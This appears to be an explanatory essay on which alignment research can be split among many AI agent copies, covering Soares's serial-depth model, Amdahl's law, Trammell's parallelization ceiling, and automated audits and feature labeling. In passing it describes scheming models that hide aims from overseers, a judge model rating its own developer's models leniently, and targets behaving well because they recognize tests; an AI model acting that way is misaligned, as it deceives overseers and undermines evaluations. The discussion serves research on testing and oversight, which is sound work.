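# Which alignment research can be done in parallel, and which must be done in sequence

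## What makes alignment research parallel or serial?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking that they do. This work varies widely. Some researchers ask a language model thousands of trick questions to find out when it lies. Others try to work out what a model's internal computations do, and a few prove theorems about idealized reasoners that nobody has built. Researchers call a line of work with its own central question and methods an agenda. Two examples are interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems that outperform them.

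AI agents now do some alignment research. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a training cluster. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all rely heavily on agents doing alignment research in their plans for making later systems safe. Unlike human researchers, agents can be copied, so a company with one useful agent and enough chips can run ten thousand copies at once.

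It is hard to tell how much running more copies of AI models would speed up alignment research while the models themselves keep improving. It helps to imagine frozen capability, where nobody uses a more capable AI model than those that already exist, but the number of running copies may grow. Some alignment research would then go much faster, and some would barely speed up. A large part of the difference depends on whether the tasks have to wait for one another.

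### Dependencies between tasks

Parallel work divides into pieces that people can do at the same time because no piece needs another's results. In serial work, each step needs the result of the one before. Building a house involves both. Ten painters can paint ten rooms in the time one painter takes to paint one. But the walls can't go up until the foundation has set, and the roof can't go on until the walls are up, so hiring a hundred more roofers in the first week wouldn't finish the house any sooner.

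Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its model behaves worse when nobody seems to be watching. Once somebody has written a good test, one agent can run it on coding tasks, another on medical questions and a hundred more on other subjects, all at the same time. But suppose the results look odd, and the test turns out to measure mostly whether the model recognizes tests. Somebody then has to work out what went wrong, design a new test and check whether it has the same flaw before anyone can rely on it to judge a training method. Extra agents assigned to that last step can't start until the earlier steps are finished.

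Most projects include both parallel and serial work. A project cannot take less time than its longest chain of steps that must be done in order, however many people work on it.

Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them simultaneously and combine the results. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) makes this point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* by comparing research with manufacturing. A factory owner who doubles all the inputs can at least make twice as much of everything, but two research teams might do the same work, and a second copy of a finding is worth almost nothing.

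Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster. Adding engineers, however many, would not double productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. If they had an accurate enough simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and he includes Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. He is writing about research and development in general, and AI development in particular, but the point also applies to alignment. Whether a piece of work is serial depends partly on the tools and knowledge available at the time. For example, hundreds of researchers could not work on interpretability in parallel until someone had a workable method for reading the networks in question.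 Once such a method exists, many people can apply it to many models.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gave the best-known numerical example of this distinction. He supposed that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in 5-year chunks that researchers can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in 5 years. (He thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would take 10 years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years.) The remaining 100 person-years form four chunks that each take 25 consecutive years. Four people could work on these chunks at the same time, but adding more people wouldn't finish any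 of them sooner.

In this model, having more than 40 people doesn't shorten the project. Forty people can finish everything in 25 years, with four working on the long chunks and 36 each doing five short chunks in a row. With 184 people, the short chunks are done by year 5, but the long ones still take until year 25, and any additional people would have no work to do.

If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. Suppose that a line of research would complete all 900 person-years of parallel work but bring AGI 2 years closer. At the new deadline, year 24, each of the four long chunks would need another year. The field would have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years and would still have failed. Soares calls this trade "a death sentence", and within the model he is right, because the researchers would have finished the parallel work in time without it.

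He built the model to answer researchers who say their work does good on balance because it advances AI capabilities somewhat but alignment more. In his view, they overlook whether that alignment progress is serial or parallel. They tend to use up scarce serial time in exchange for parallel labor that would have been plentiful later anyway, once powerful systems existed and many more people wanted to study them.

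The conclusion depends on the numbers, and Soares himself says that his real picture is more complicated. Losing 2 years would not matter if AGI were 40 years off, or if the longest chain took 5 years instead of 25. Soares regards 25 years as optimistic, since he thinks new concepts sometimes have to wait for a new generation of researchers, but nobody has measured the chain's length. The model also assumes that an unfinished theory is useless. If 24 years of work gave people a partial understanding that was good enough for the systems of the day, and those systems could then help with the rest, losing 2 years would be harmful but not fatal. The toy model is therefore a poor guide to how much serial work alignment needs, but it does show why a total in person-years can badly mislead anyone who doesn't ask about the longest chain.

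A freeze on capability could help serial work by pushing back the deadline, which would leave more time for the four long chunks. The extra copies running during the freeze would add labor, but that would not help with the long chunks.

Soares's rule of thumb is that alignment work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, since many people can make observations at the same time, and more serial the more it depends on a good theoretical framework. His clearest example of parallel work is "AI psychologizing", in which many people could come to understand what an artificial mind is thinking and how, if such minds were reasonably comprehensible and there were good tools for looking inside them. He doubts that anyone will get that far, but if they did, he could imagine most of the person-years in alignment going into this work. He considers work more serial if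 it needs a theory of minds or optimization, or just the right concepts for thinking about them. He places much of current alignment research in between.

The idea is older than Soares's model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, wrote about "total serial research depth" in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He thought the most likely reason for failing to get "friendly AI" (FAI), roughly what people now call aligned AI, was the depth of research needed for a theory of how a system could improve itself and stay stable. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to him, restates his argument that safety work probably depends more than AI work in general on insights that build on one another. It therefore divides less well among many researchers and falls behind when a growing economy speeds everything up.

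That comparison is more contentious than the distinction itself. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's post that the case rested on many claims that were unlikely to all be true, including that the outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals. Christiano also appears to reject the view that safety research is less parallel than AI research, according to an answer in the online question thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, which cites a podcast interview with him. Much of this disagreement is about what solving alignment would require. People who expect to need a deep theory of minds will expect long chains of dependent steps, while those who expect many practical methods, tested on real systems, to be enough will expect short ones.

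### Length, checking and importance

Whether research can be done in parallel is a different question from whether it is easy for AI. A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, discusses which research to hand over to AI agents and treats parallelizability as one consideration among several. The others include how easily the work breaks into short tasks, how easily people can be fooled about its quality, and how directly it leads to aligning very powerful systems.

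Whether tasks can be done in parallel depends on whether they need each other's results, not on how long each one takes. The post's example is building high-quality datasets and environments, the simulated settings in which developers train or test a model. Each dataset takes a good deal of time, but a hundred teams can build a hundred datasets at once because none needs another's. Work made up of short steps that must be done in sequence is also common. When someone debugs a failing training run, for example, each step may take only ten minutes, but none can start until the previous result is in.

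Task length matters because agents can handle short tasks before long ones. The post borrows a threshold from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress, in which AIs could replace the coding staff of an AGI project once they have a time horizon of 130 work-years, meaning that they can manage tasks which would take a person that long. If the same threshold applied to alignment researchers, which the post calls a naive assumption, the forecast for replacing them would be around 2031. An agenda that breaks into tasks of a couple of hours would get help much sooner. If capabilities are frozen, running more of the same agents will do little for a task that is too long for them and that nobody can find a way to split up.

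Even work that divides well among researchers has to be checked. A few years ago, interpretability attracted many new researchers, and the work divided well among them. They could explain perhaps 40 to 60 percent of a given model behavior, measured by how closely the explanation reproduced the model's internal activity. The results looked interesting, but what people needed to know for safety was plausibly in the last few percent, where an explanation has to account for 99 percent or more. The researchers weren't cheating, but their measure was only loosely related to what they cared about. The field corrected itself, partly because other researchers pushed back. If a thousand agents made the same mistake, they would produce far more papers, but no more people would be able to see what was wrong with them.

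An agenda's importance is also separate from how easily it can be done in parallel, since an agenda can absorb any number of agents and still be a slow way to reach the goal. The post gives a hypothetical example about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and works against the people overseeing it. One group of researchers tries to make models robust against every kind of hostile input. Another uses interpretability to find the components that hold the model's objectives and tries to make those robust. The post predicts that if agents sped up both groups equally, the second would solve the problem much sooner, because the first has taken on a harder problem than it needed to solve.

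The post adds a more political consideration, which is whether the companies that own the agents can recognize the work's value. The post's author sees little chance that AI companies would devote all their automated researchers to infra-Bayesianism, a highly mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, even if it turned out to be the best path to alignment.

### More copies, faster copies and better copies

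"More AI labor" can mean that more agents are running, that each agent works faster, or that each agent is better at research. People often multiply these together. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, an interview study from the research institute Forethought, asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times faster. The study describes this as a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor. That is correct as a count of labor, but of these two factors, only speed shortens serial work. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year chunks consists entirely of thinking. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster would finish it in 10 months, but at ordinary speed it would take 25 years even with 30 or 900 researchers.

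*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, compares imaginary AI companies that have the same total computing power but differ in their workers and how long they have. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none of them above the median in quality, and only a week. AutomatedCorp, where AI has taken over the research, has 200,000 workers, all world-class and 50 times faster than a human. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would get far less done than NormalCorp should expect AutomatedCorp to get far more done. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. The guess is about AI development in general, and they offer it as an aid to intuition.

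In the discussion below the post, one commenter thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one, because a thousand research groups might well arrive at the same 20 insights 50 times over, and because some things take a fixed amount of time. Someone conceded in reply that dividing up the work might carry a heavy penalty. If the value of added workers grows only as their number raised to the power 0.4, about the harshest penalty this person had heard of, then having 50 times as many workers is worth as much as making the original workers about 5 times faster (50 to the power 0.4 is 4.8). The workers in AutomatedCorp are also 50 times faster, and the penalty doesn't apply to that gain.

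Thinking faster can speed up research only to a point, because research also involves experiments. Experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some of the computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening any single run takes a technical advance such as faster chips. If each step in a chain of research is a three-week training run followed by a day of thought, an agent that thinks 30 times faster cuts each step from 22 days to a little over 21.

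Better copies could also help by needing fewer steps. Research taste is skill in judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. A researcher with good taste may go straight to the experiment that a weaker one reaches on the sixth attempt. Trammell expects AI systems' research taste to improve much faster than people's can, and he lists this as a way for automation to speed up research, separate from increasing the number of researchers.

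Frozen capability rules out that improvement, at least where it requires a more capable model. Existing models can still be run faster, on better chips or with more efficient software, which directly shortens the thinking time in a serial chain. More copies can help with such a chain only indirectly. They can try several candidates for the next step at once, which finds a working one sooner, or build a tool that makes it possible to divide a step, like the simulator in Trammell's factory.

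## How much faster does research go when researchers are added?

Computer scientists faced this question before alignment researchers did, because a program that runs on many processors also has parts that must wait for other parts. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, set out the basic argument in 1967. Suppose a share s of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among N workers. Then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

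where s is the serial fraction, the share of the work that nobody can divide.

A test of whether a model lies might take one researcher 100 weeks, with 10 spent designing the test and 90 running it on thousands of small cases. Ten researchers still need 10 weeks for the design, but they finish the running in 9, so the project takes 19 weeks and is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred researchers need 10.9 weeks, which is 9.2 times as fast. A thousand need a little over 10 weeks, and adding more can't raise the speedup above 10 times. At that point, shortening the design helps much more than adding researchers. If the design took only 5 weeks, a hundred researchers would finish in 5.9, about 17 times as fast as the lone researcher.

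By the same arithmetic, no workforce gets more than a 40-fold speedup in Soares's toy model, because the longest chain is 2.5 percent of the total. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed also overstates the speedup. If the honesty test were pure thinking, Forethought's 30 copies, each thinking 30 times faster, would finish it in about three days. That is a 231-fold speedup rather than a 900-fold one, because faster thinking speeds up every step by 30 times, but having 30 copies adds only a 7.7-fold speedup.

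The maximum speedup from adding researchers is 1/s, where s is the fraction of the work that must be done in sequence. In a real alignment agenda s is a guess, and guessing 1 percent instead of 10 percent raises the estimated maximum from 10-fold to 100-fold.

Amdahl's law also treats the size of the project as fixed. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, replied in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems. If the hundred researchers have the full 100 weeks, they spend 10 on the design and 90 running the test, and in those 90 weeks they do 9,000 weeks' worth of running. In general they do s + (1 − s)N times as much work as one person, where s is now the share of the calendar that the serial part takes up, so here they do about 90 times as much. Gustafson's formula is therefore more relevant to a laboratory that wants to check every model on every subject,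 and Amdahl's to one that urgently needs to know whether the test means anything. Gustafson's result also holds only if one design works for a hundred times as many cases.

### Duplicated work

In both formulas the divisible part divides perfectly. Running a fixed test on a list of cases is close to that, but research is often messier, since two teams may have the same idea in the same month. Economists who study growth fold this waste into an exponent:

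pace of progress ∝ N^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by only 41 percent, and it takes 100 times the researchers to get 10 times the pace. Work that would take ten people 10 years would then take a thousand people one year, using 1,000 person-years of labor instead of 100. This would usually be impractical with human researchers but might be well worth doing with agents.

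The model behind the exponent goes back to the economist Charles Jones (1995). Earlier theories implied that growth should speed up as countries put more resources into research, and he argued that the record of the industrialized economies did not fit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a version of his model to AI. In this version, two things reduce how much extra researchers add. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and λ accounts for this. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β (beta) measures how quickly.

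Duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find look alike in historical data, which is the main reason estimates of λ are so weak. When the research workforce and the technology both grow steadily, the technology grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. If it has grown half as fast, the data fit equally well with no duplication and ideas getting harder quickly (λ = 1, β = 2) or with heavy duplication and ideas getting harder more slowly (λ = 0.5, β = 1). But if the number of researchers rose 100-fold tomorrow, the pace of progress would at first rise 100-fold in the first case and only 10-fold in the second. Technology also has no natural unit of measurement, so, as Tadepalli notes, the data can determine λ only in combination with the other parameters.

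Economists can estimate some of the combinations. One is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli collects published values of about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.2 to 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 (range 1.1 to 3.2) for language models. These values all concern AI capabilities. No one can calculate such a value for alignment, because the field has no agreed measure of output comparable to the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. The value of 0.4 in the discussion of AutomatedCorp came only from a commenter's memory. To estimate λ on its own, someone would have to vary the number of researchers working on the same problem over the same period. Trammell proposes roughly this experiment with AI agents.

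λ may also not be constant. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write Jones's model in terms of elasticities that can change as the inputs grow. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. They expect the elasticity to fall when agents can help with only some parts of the research, for instance because they lack taste, or when experiments need computing power that isn't growing as fast as the number of agents.

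Under Amdahl's law, the elasticity of speed with respect to researchers in the honesty test is 0.9 at one researcher, 0.47 at ten and 0.08 at a hundred. Someone who measured it at ten researchers and assumed it would stay at 0.47 would expect increasing the staff from ten to 1,000 to make the project almost 9 times faster. It would actually make the project 1.9 times faster.

| Researchers | Speedup under Amdahl's law, s = 0.1 | Speedup with an exponent, λ = 0.5 |
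|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 100 |

The two columns are nearly the same at a hundred researchers, and few human research projects get much larger than that. At ten thousand, about the number of agents people have in mind, the columns differ by a factor of ten.

### Trammell's ceiling

The exponent models allow for diminishing returns, but in them a large enough workforce can still make technology advance at any speed. Trammell thinks this can't be right, for the reason his robot factory example illustrates.

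His July 2026 article and the longer paper behind it, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, therefore add parallelization technology to the model as a separate quantity. The scarcer of the two, researchers or the technology for using them at the same time, then limits effective research input. If P is the number of researchers that current tools can keep usefully busy, the N in the exponent formula becomes the smaller of N and P.

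Suppose P is 1,000 and λ is 0.5. A thousand agents work about 32 times as fast as one, and so do ten thousand, because 9,000 of them have nothing useful to do. To reach the 100-fold pace in the table, someone has to raise P to 10,000 first, and Trammell points out that raising P is a research problem with the same constraints as any other.

Even a company with a huge number of chips could not avoid sequential research by running every possible experiment at once. In Trammell's extreme example, a model with 10 trillion parameters, even if each were a single bit, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all would take a device so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose well partly because of what they learned from earlier ones. Each experiment also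 takes a minimum amount of time, because some of its steps must be done in sequence.

Agents may start with a much higher P than people do, because new copies can begin with identical weights and the same context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. For this reason, Trammell expects a large one-time jump when research shifts from humans to machines. A limit remains after the jump, and a fast-growing population of agents could reach it.

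He is mainly interested in whether automated AI research would feed on itself, with better algorithms letting the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. The usual models predict an explosion if algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. Trammell adds the growth of parallelization technology and gets three cases:

- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual prediction stands.
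- If it falls behind the inputs but still outpaces the technological frontier, the explosion comes more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Freezing capabilities interrupts this loop because better algorithms may no longer be used to build more capable models. The practical questions for alignment research under a freeze are how large P is for each agenda and whether existing models can help raise it. An agent no smarter than the others can raise P by building a shared database of experiments, or a tool that lets a thousand other agents test their ideas separately.

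Nobody knows how large P is today. Trammell gives no estimate and says that researchers have barely studied the question. He also thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them. If so, the ceiling has rarely mattered, and history offers little evidence of how high it is. His paper suggests one historical study, of the improvements people have made in a contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. People could have found these improvements all at once if they work separately, but probably had to find them in order if they work only in combination.

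### When AI can do only some of the tasks

The models so far count researchers as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli objects to this with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only the total amount of research labor matters, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and some number of copies of a weak AI model would do better than a strong one. Tadepalli finds that implausible and splits research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. The result is a limit on what any number of copies can add:

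R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

R is research capacity, the most that an organization can get out of its people and AI by assigning them to tasks as well as possible. L is the number of human researchers, and α (alpha) is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how far extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. In this model, σ lies between 0 and 1. When it is near 0, tasks must be done in nearly fixed proportions, so extra work of one kind adds little if another kind is in short supply.

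Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, so α is 0.9. People leave those tasks to the agents and move to the remaining 10 percent, where each task gets ten times as much human attention as before. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, research output rises tenfold, to a limit of 10L. If σ is 0.5, abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarce human work, and the limit rises to 100L.

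An organization gets near this limit only with a very large amount of AI labor. In the model, capacity also can't exceed the total workforce, L plus X, where X is the AI labor counted in human-researcher equivalents. Take 100 people, with α at 0.9 and σ at 0.5. With 900 AI researcher-equivalents, every task gets equal attention and capacity is 1,000. Ten times as much AI labor raises capacity to about 5,300, and a hundred times as much raises it to about 9,200, near the limit of 10,000. Relative to the capacity of 1,000, these speedups exactly match those from the honesty test, 5.3 and 9.2 with a ceiling of 10, because at σ = 0.5, starting from equal attention, Tadepalli's formula becomes Amdahl's law with the human-only share as the serial fraction.

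The human-only tasks hold up research because only people can do them, though, not necessarily because they must be done in sequence. Hiring twice as many people would double the limit. Duplicated work slows progress further. In the model, the pace of progress depends on research capacity, R, raised to the power λ, so at λ = 0.5 a hundredfold gain in capacity means a tenfold gain in pace.

The limit is extremely sensitive to σ. Tadepalli's baseline value is 0.61, which gives a limit of about 370L when α is 0.9. The calibration allows any value from 0 to 0.83, and at 0.83 the limit is roughly 760,000L, which is effectively no limit. The baseline comes from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research institute Epoch AI. Values in growth models of this kind are based on how whole economies substitute capital for labor, which is very different from research on deceptive language models. Estimates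 of whether computing power can replace researchers range from almost no substitution to easy substitution.

Nobody can observe α directly either, because there is no complete list of research tasks. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, measures how long a task AI models can complete, and Tadepalli uses these measurements to estimate how fast α rises. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of task length automates about 60 percent of the work that still requires humans. One doubling would then take α from 0.9 to about 0.96 and, at σ = 0.5, raise the limit from 100L to around 600L, which adding more copies of the old model could not do.

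If capability is frozen, α stays fixed while X grows. This is close to a case Tadepalli analyzes, in which AI labor becomes abundant but the human-only share of tasks shrinks too slowly, so those tasks eventually limit the pace of research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough, and Tadepalli's equations also allow for this. But both results require α to keep rising. They are therefore reasons to expect a freeze to make a big difference to the pace of research, and they give little reason for optimism about what copies could do during one.

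For alignment, it would make sense to estimate α separately for each agenda. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any research field depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. An agenda that is mostly running and scoring experiments could have a high α today, while one that is mostly deciding what "deception" should mean could have a low one. Neither estimate would help much in predicting the effect of a chip shortage, because Tadepalli's X counts only AI labor and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

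### Human judgment as the bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) is about the people who direct the agents. It is a preprint with a deliberately simple model, and its equations support some of its conclusions but not the boldest ones.

Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. An agent can guess what the person wants for most of them, but a fraction ν (nu) are novel, and the person has to spell those out. The person also spends a constant amount of effort per decision on checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. Total human effort is then

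H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing up. A task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Liang is candid that the assumptions already contain this result and calls it "essentially bookkeeping".

Liang does claim to derive a less obvious result, that either an agent handles the whole task and human effort stops growing with the task's size, or human effort grows in proportion to it. In the second case, better agents shrink the multiplier, but the growth stays proportional. But this result follows almost as directly, since every term in the sum is a constant times E. In Liang's simulations, effort grows as E to the power 1.0, which was almost inevitable because each simulated decision takes the same average effort by design.

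In Liang's model of team size, n people, each with agents, share the work, and every extra person adds coordination. Agents add more because they produce more material that colleagues have to fit together. With Liang's numbers, the best team for a task shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 when agents make everyone ten times as productive. The time needed falls from 100 units to 55, a modest gain from a tenfold improvement. This result depends heavily on the effort assumed for fitting this material together. If that effort is zero, the same formula gives a best team of 32 people, who finish in 32 units. Tools that merge results easily would therefore be very useful, which agrees with Trammell.

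Liang then concludes that insight is fundamentally serial, so more agents cannot speed it up, but this does not follow from the equations. The decisions in them are roughly independent, which would make them parallel, and the team model divides the novel ones among n people. To reach the conclusion, Liang has to assume that each insight depends on the one before it. That may well be true of some research, and Soares believes it is true of alignment theory.

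Liang uses the same premise to interpret a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. If a tenth of scientific work is serial insight, Amdahl's law allows a tenfold speedup. Liang says this yields exactly Amodei's timeline, but it yields only the 10-year figure. Five years would require a serial share of 5 percent, and nobody has measured the share.

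Liang thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that agents don't learn during a task. Under that assumption, if a task has 10,000 decisions and a tenth are novel, a person has to specify 1,000 of them. If the agent instead learned from every answer, and the chance that the next decision is novel fell as 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far, the person would have to specify about 10. Human effort on specification would then grow with the logarithm of the task's size, and the middle ground that Liang rules out would exist. But if the person still needed a twentieth of a unit of effort to inspect each decision, inspection would add 500 units, however fast the agent learned.

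According to Liang, no current system learns this way, because current agents take in new context during a task but do not change their weights. A freeze on capability would presumably rule out retraining agents to make them more capable. It would not stop them from keeping and sharing good notes. Liang's model leaves open how far notes could lower ν, which is an empirical question.

### Many independent attempts

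Sometimes a research team needs only one good idea, and it can use ten thousand agents to look for it. The value of those agents then depends on how much ideas vary in quality, and especially on how common exceptional ideas are.

Suppose first that the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation of 15. The best of 100 independent attempts scores about 138 on average, and the best of 10,000 scores about 158. Making a hundred times as many attempts therefore raises the best score by about 20 points, and another hundredfold increase would raise it by less.

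If quality has a heavy tail, most ideas are mediocre and a few are far better. A standard example is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, where the chance of finding an idea at least x times as good as the minimum is 1/x². If the minimum quality is 1, the average idea has a quality of 2, the best of 100 averages about 18, and the best of 10,000 averages about 177. A hundred times the effort therefore produces a best idea ten times as good. That is the same return as λ = 0.5, and in general a tail index of *a* behaves like an exponent of 1/*a*. Adding agents therefore helps more when the tail is heavier.

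We don't know which of these describes alignment research, and it probably varies. Adjusting the settings of a training method that already works looks more like the bell curve, since most adjustments make a small difference. The search for a new method might have a heavy tail. If it does, parallel search could help a lot even on problems that seem to need a single insight, as long as one attempt doesn't take a researcher ten years.

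Better taste can help more than a great many extra attempts. If only an idea scoring 175 or more on the earlier bell curve will solve the problem, about one attempt in 3.5 million succeeds, and 10,000 agents making one attempt each have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding such an idea. Raising the average score of the agents' ideas from 100 to 115 increases that chance to 27 percent. Achieving the same improvement just by adding agents would take about 110 times as many. Agents can still be added when capability is frozen, but their taste mostly can't be improved.

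The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, but Trammell notes that copies of one model have highly correlated biases. In his example, quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Suppose that three quarters of the variance in quality is common to all the copies because they share blind spots and favorite ideas. Ten thousand attempts then gain about 29 points over the average instead of 58, the same gain as from 23 independent researchers of the same ability.

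Somebody also has to recognize the best attempt. If the score used to choose among attempts has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the gain again halves, even when the attempts are fully independent. Choosing the top-scoring attempt out of a million then gains about 36 points on average, slightly less than the 38 gained by choosing the best of a hundred with perfect judgment.

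## Which alignment tasks divide well among many agents?

Several kinds of alignment work consist of many separate cases, such as scenarios to try on a model or papers to check, so a laboratory can give each case to a different agent. Somebody still has to choose the cases, and the agents' mistakes are much easier to catch in some kinds of work than in others.

### Behavioral evaluations and automated audits

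A behavioral evaluation tests what a model does in situations its developers worry about, such as whether it lies to a user when a lie would help it finish a task. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for such tests, automates most of the work. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. An AI model called the auditor then plays the user, invents whatever tools and files the scenario needs, and talks to the target model over many turns. It can roll the conversation back and try something else. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as user deception and self-preservation.

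In Petri, each seed instruction gets its own auditor, and no auditor needs to know what the others are finding. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models taking turns as the auditor, for a total of 7,770 conversations. The same five models each judged every conversation. With enough computing power, all the conversations could take place at once. Combining the results is easy, since researchers can average the scores and sort the transcripts to find the ones worth reading. Anthropic reports that its researchers took more than an afternoon to build one evaluation, on how much models depend on their written reasoning, and about 15 minutes to rebuild it with Petri.

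The auditors and judges also make mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an auditor, confused its role with the target's in about 10 percent of conversations and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30 percent. In preliminary tests, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Newer models presumably make fewer such errors. Running more conversations averages out a judge's random errors but does not remove its biases. GPT-5, for example, rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did. Using judges from several companies helps, because their biases differ.

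A flaw in the scenario is worse, because it can affect every conversation. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model working on its own would report wrongdoing by the organization it worked for. But the auditor sometimes set the model up as an assistant that raised its concern with a user and waited for instructions, then asked it leading questions about whether any authorities should know. Those conversations tested how well the model followed hints, and running ten thousand of them would just measure that more precisely. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions, but this only partly fixed the problem.

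Some models tried to blow the whistle on a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents they had read explicitly described this as harmless. A high rate of whistleblowing might therefore mean that a model is playing along with a story. To find out, Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, identified four factors that might matter and designed controlled comparisons to test them. Each comparison was easy to run in parallel, but nobody could have designed it before reading the first batch of transcripts. The main serial parts of evaluation work are deciding what to measure and this cycle of running a test, reading the results and redesigning the test.

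Adding auditors also doesn't necessarily widen the range of scenarios tested. In Anthropic's experience, the models of late 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one seed into many variants. If that is still true, additional auditors will mostly test variations on ideas that people have already had. The auditors also share habits that could reveal to the target that it is being tested. Anthropic found the word "curious" 233 times more often in the auditors' messages than in human chats. If the target behaves well because it recognizes the style, thousands of conversations will give unwarranted reassurance for the same reason.

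### Labeling the features inside a model

Interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one concept. A single autoencoder produces tens of thousands of features, according to *From Input to Output* (2026). These features are unlabeled, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

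Researchers at OpenAI started automating this in 2023, when they had a language model write explanations for individual neurons in another model. Later researchers, whose work *DECODE* (2026) reviews, extended the method to features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a detailed recipe:

1. One model sees up to 30 excerpts of text in which the feature fires, some strongly and some weakly, and writes a one-sentence description.
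2. A different model sees only the description and up to 150 new excerpts, and predicts for each whether the feature fires.
3. The two models then swap roles.

The second set of excerpts comes from different articles, so a description that only fits the first set does badly. Up to 50 of the new excerpts are deliberately hard, because a similar feature fires on them instead. Suppose a feature responds only to cats but gets the label "animals". Most random text has no animals in it, so the label would do well on ordinary excerpts but much worse on excerpts about dogs.

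Each feature is a separate task, so no description has to wait for another, and the labels simply go into a table. The recipe was originally used on 200 features per autoencoder, including the 100 whose removal did the most damage. Both models describe every feature, so an autoencoder with 30,000 features would take 60,000 descriptions and up to 9 million yes-or-no predictions. Each label also gets an estimated error rate without anyone having to read the label. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a version that scores each label by the share of new texts on which the prediction is correct, so a score of 0.9 means a wrong prediction on about one text in ten.

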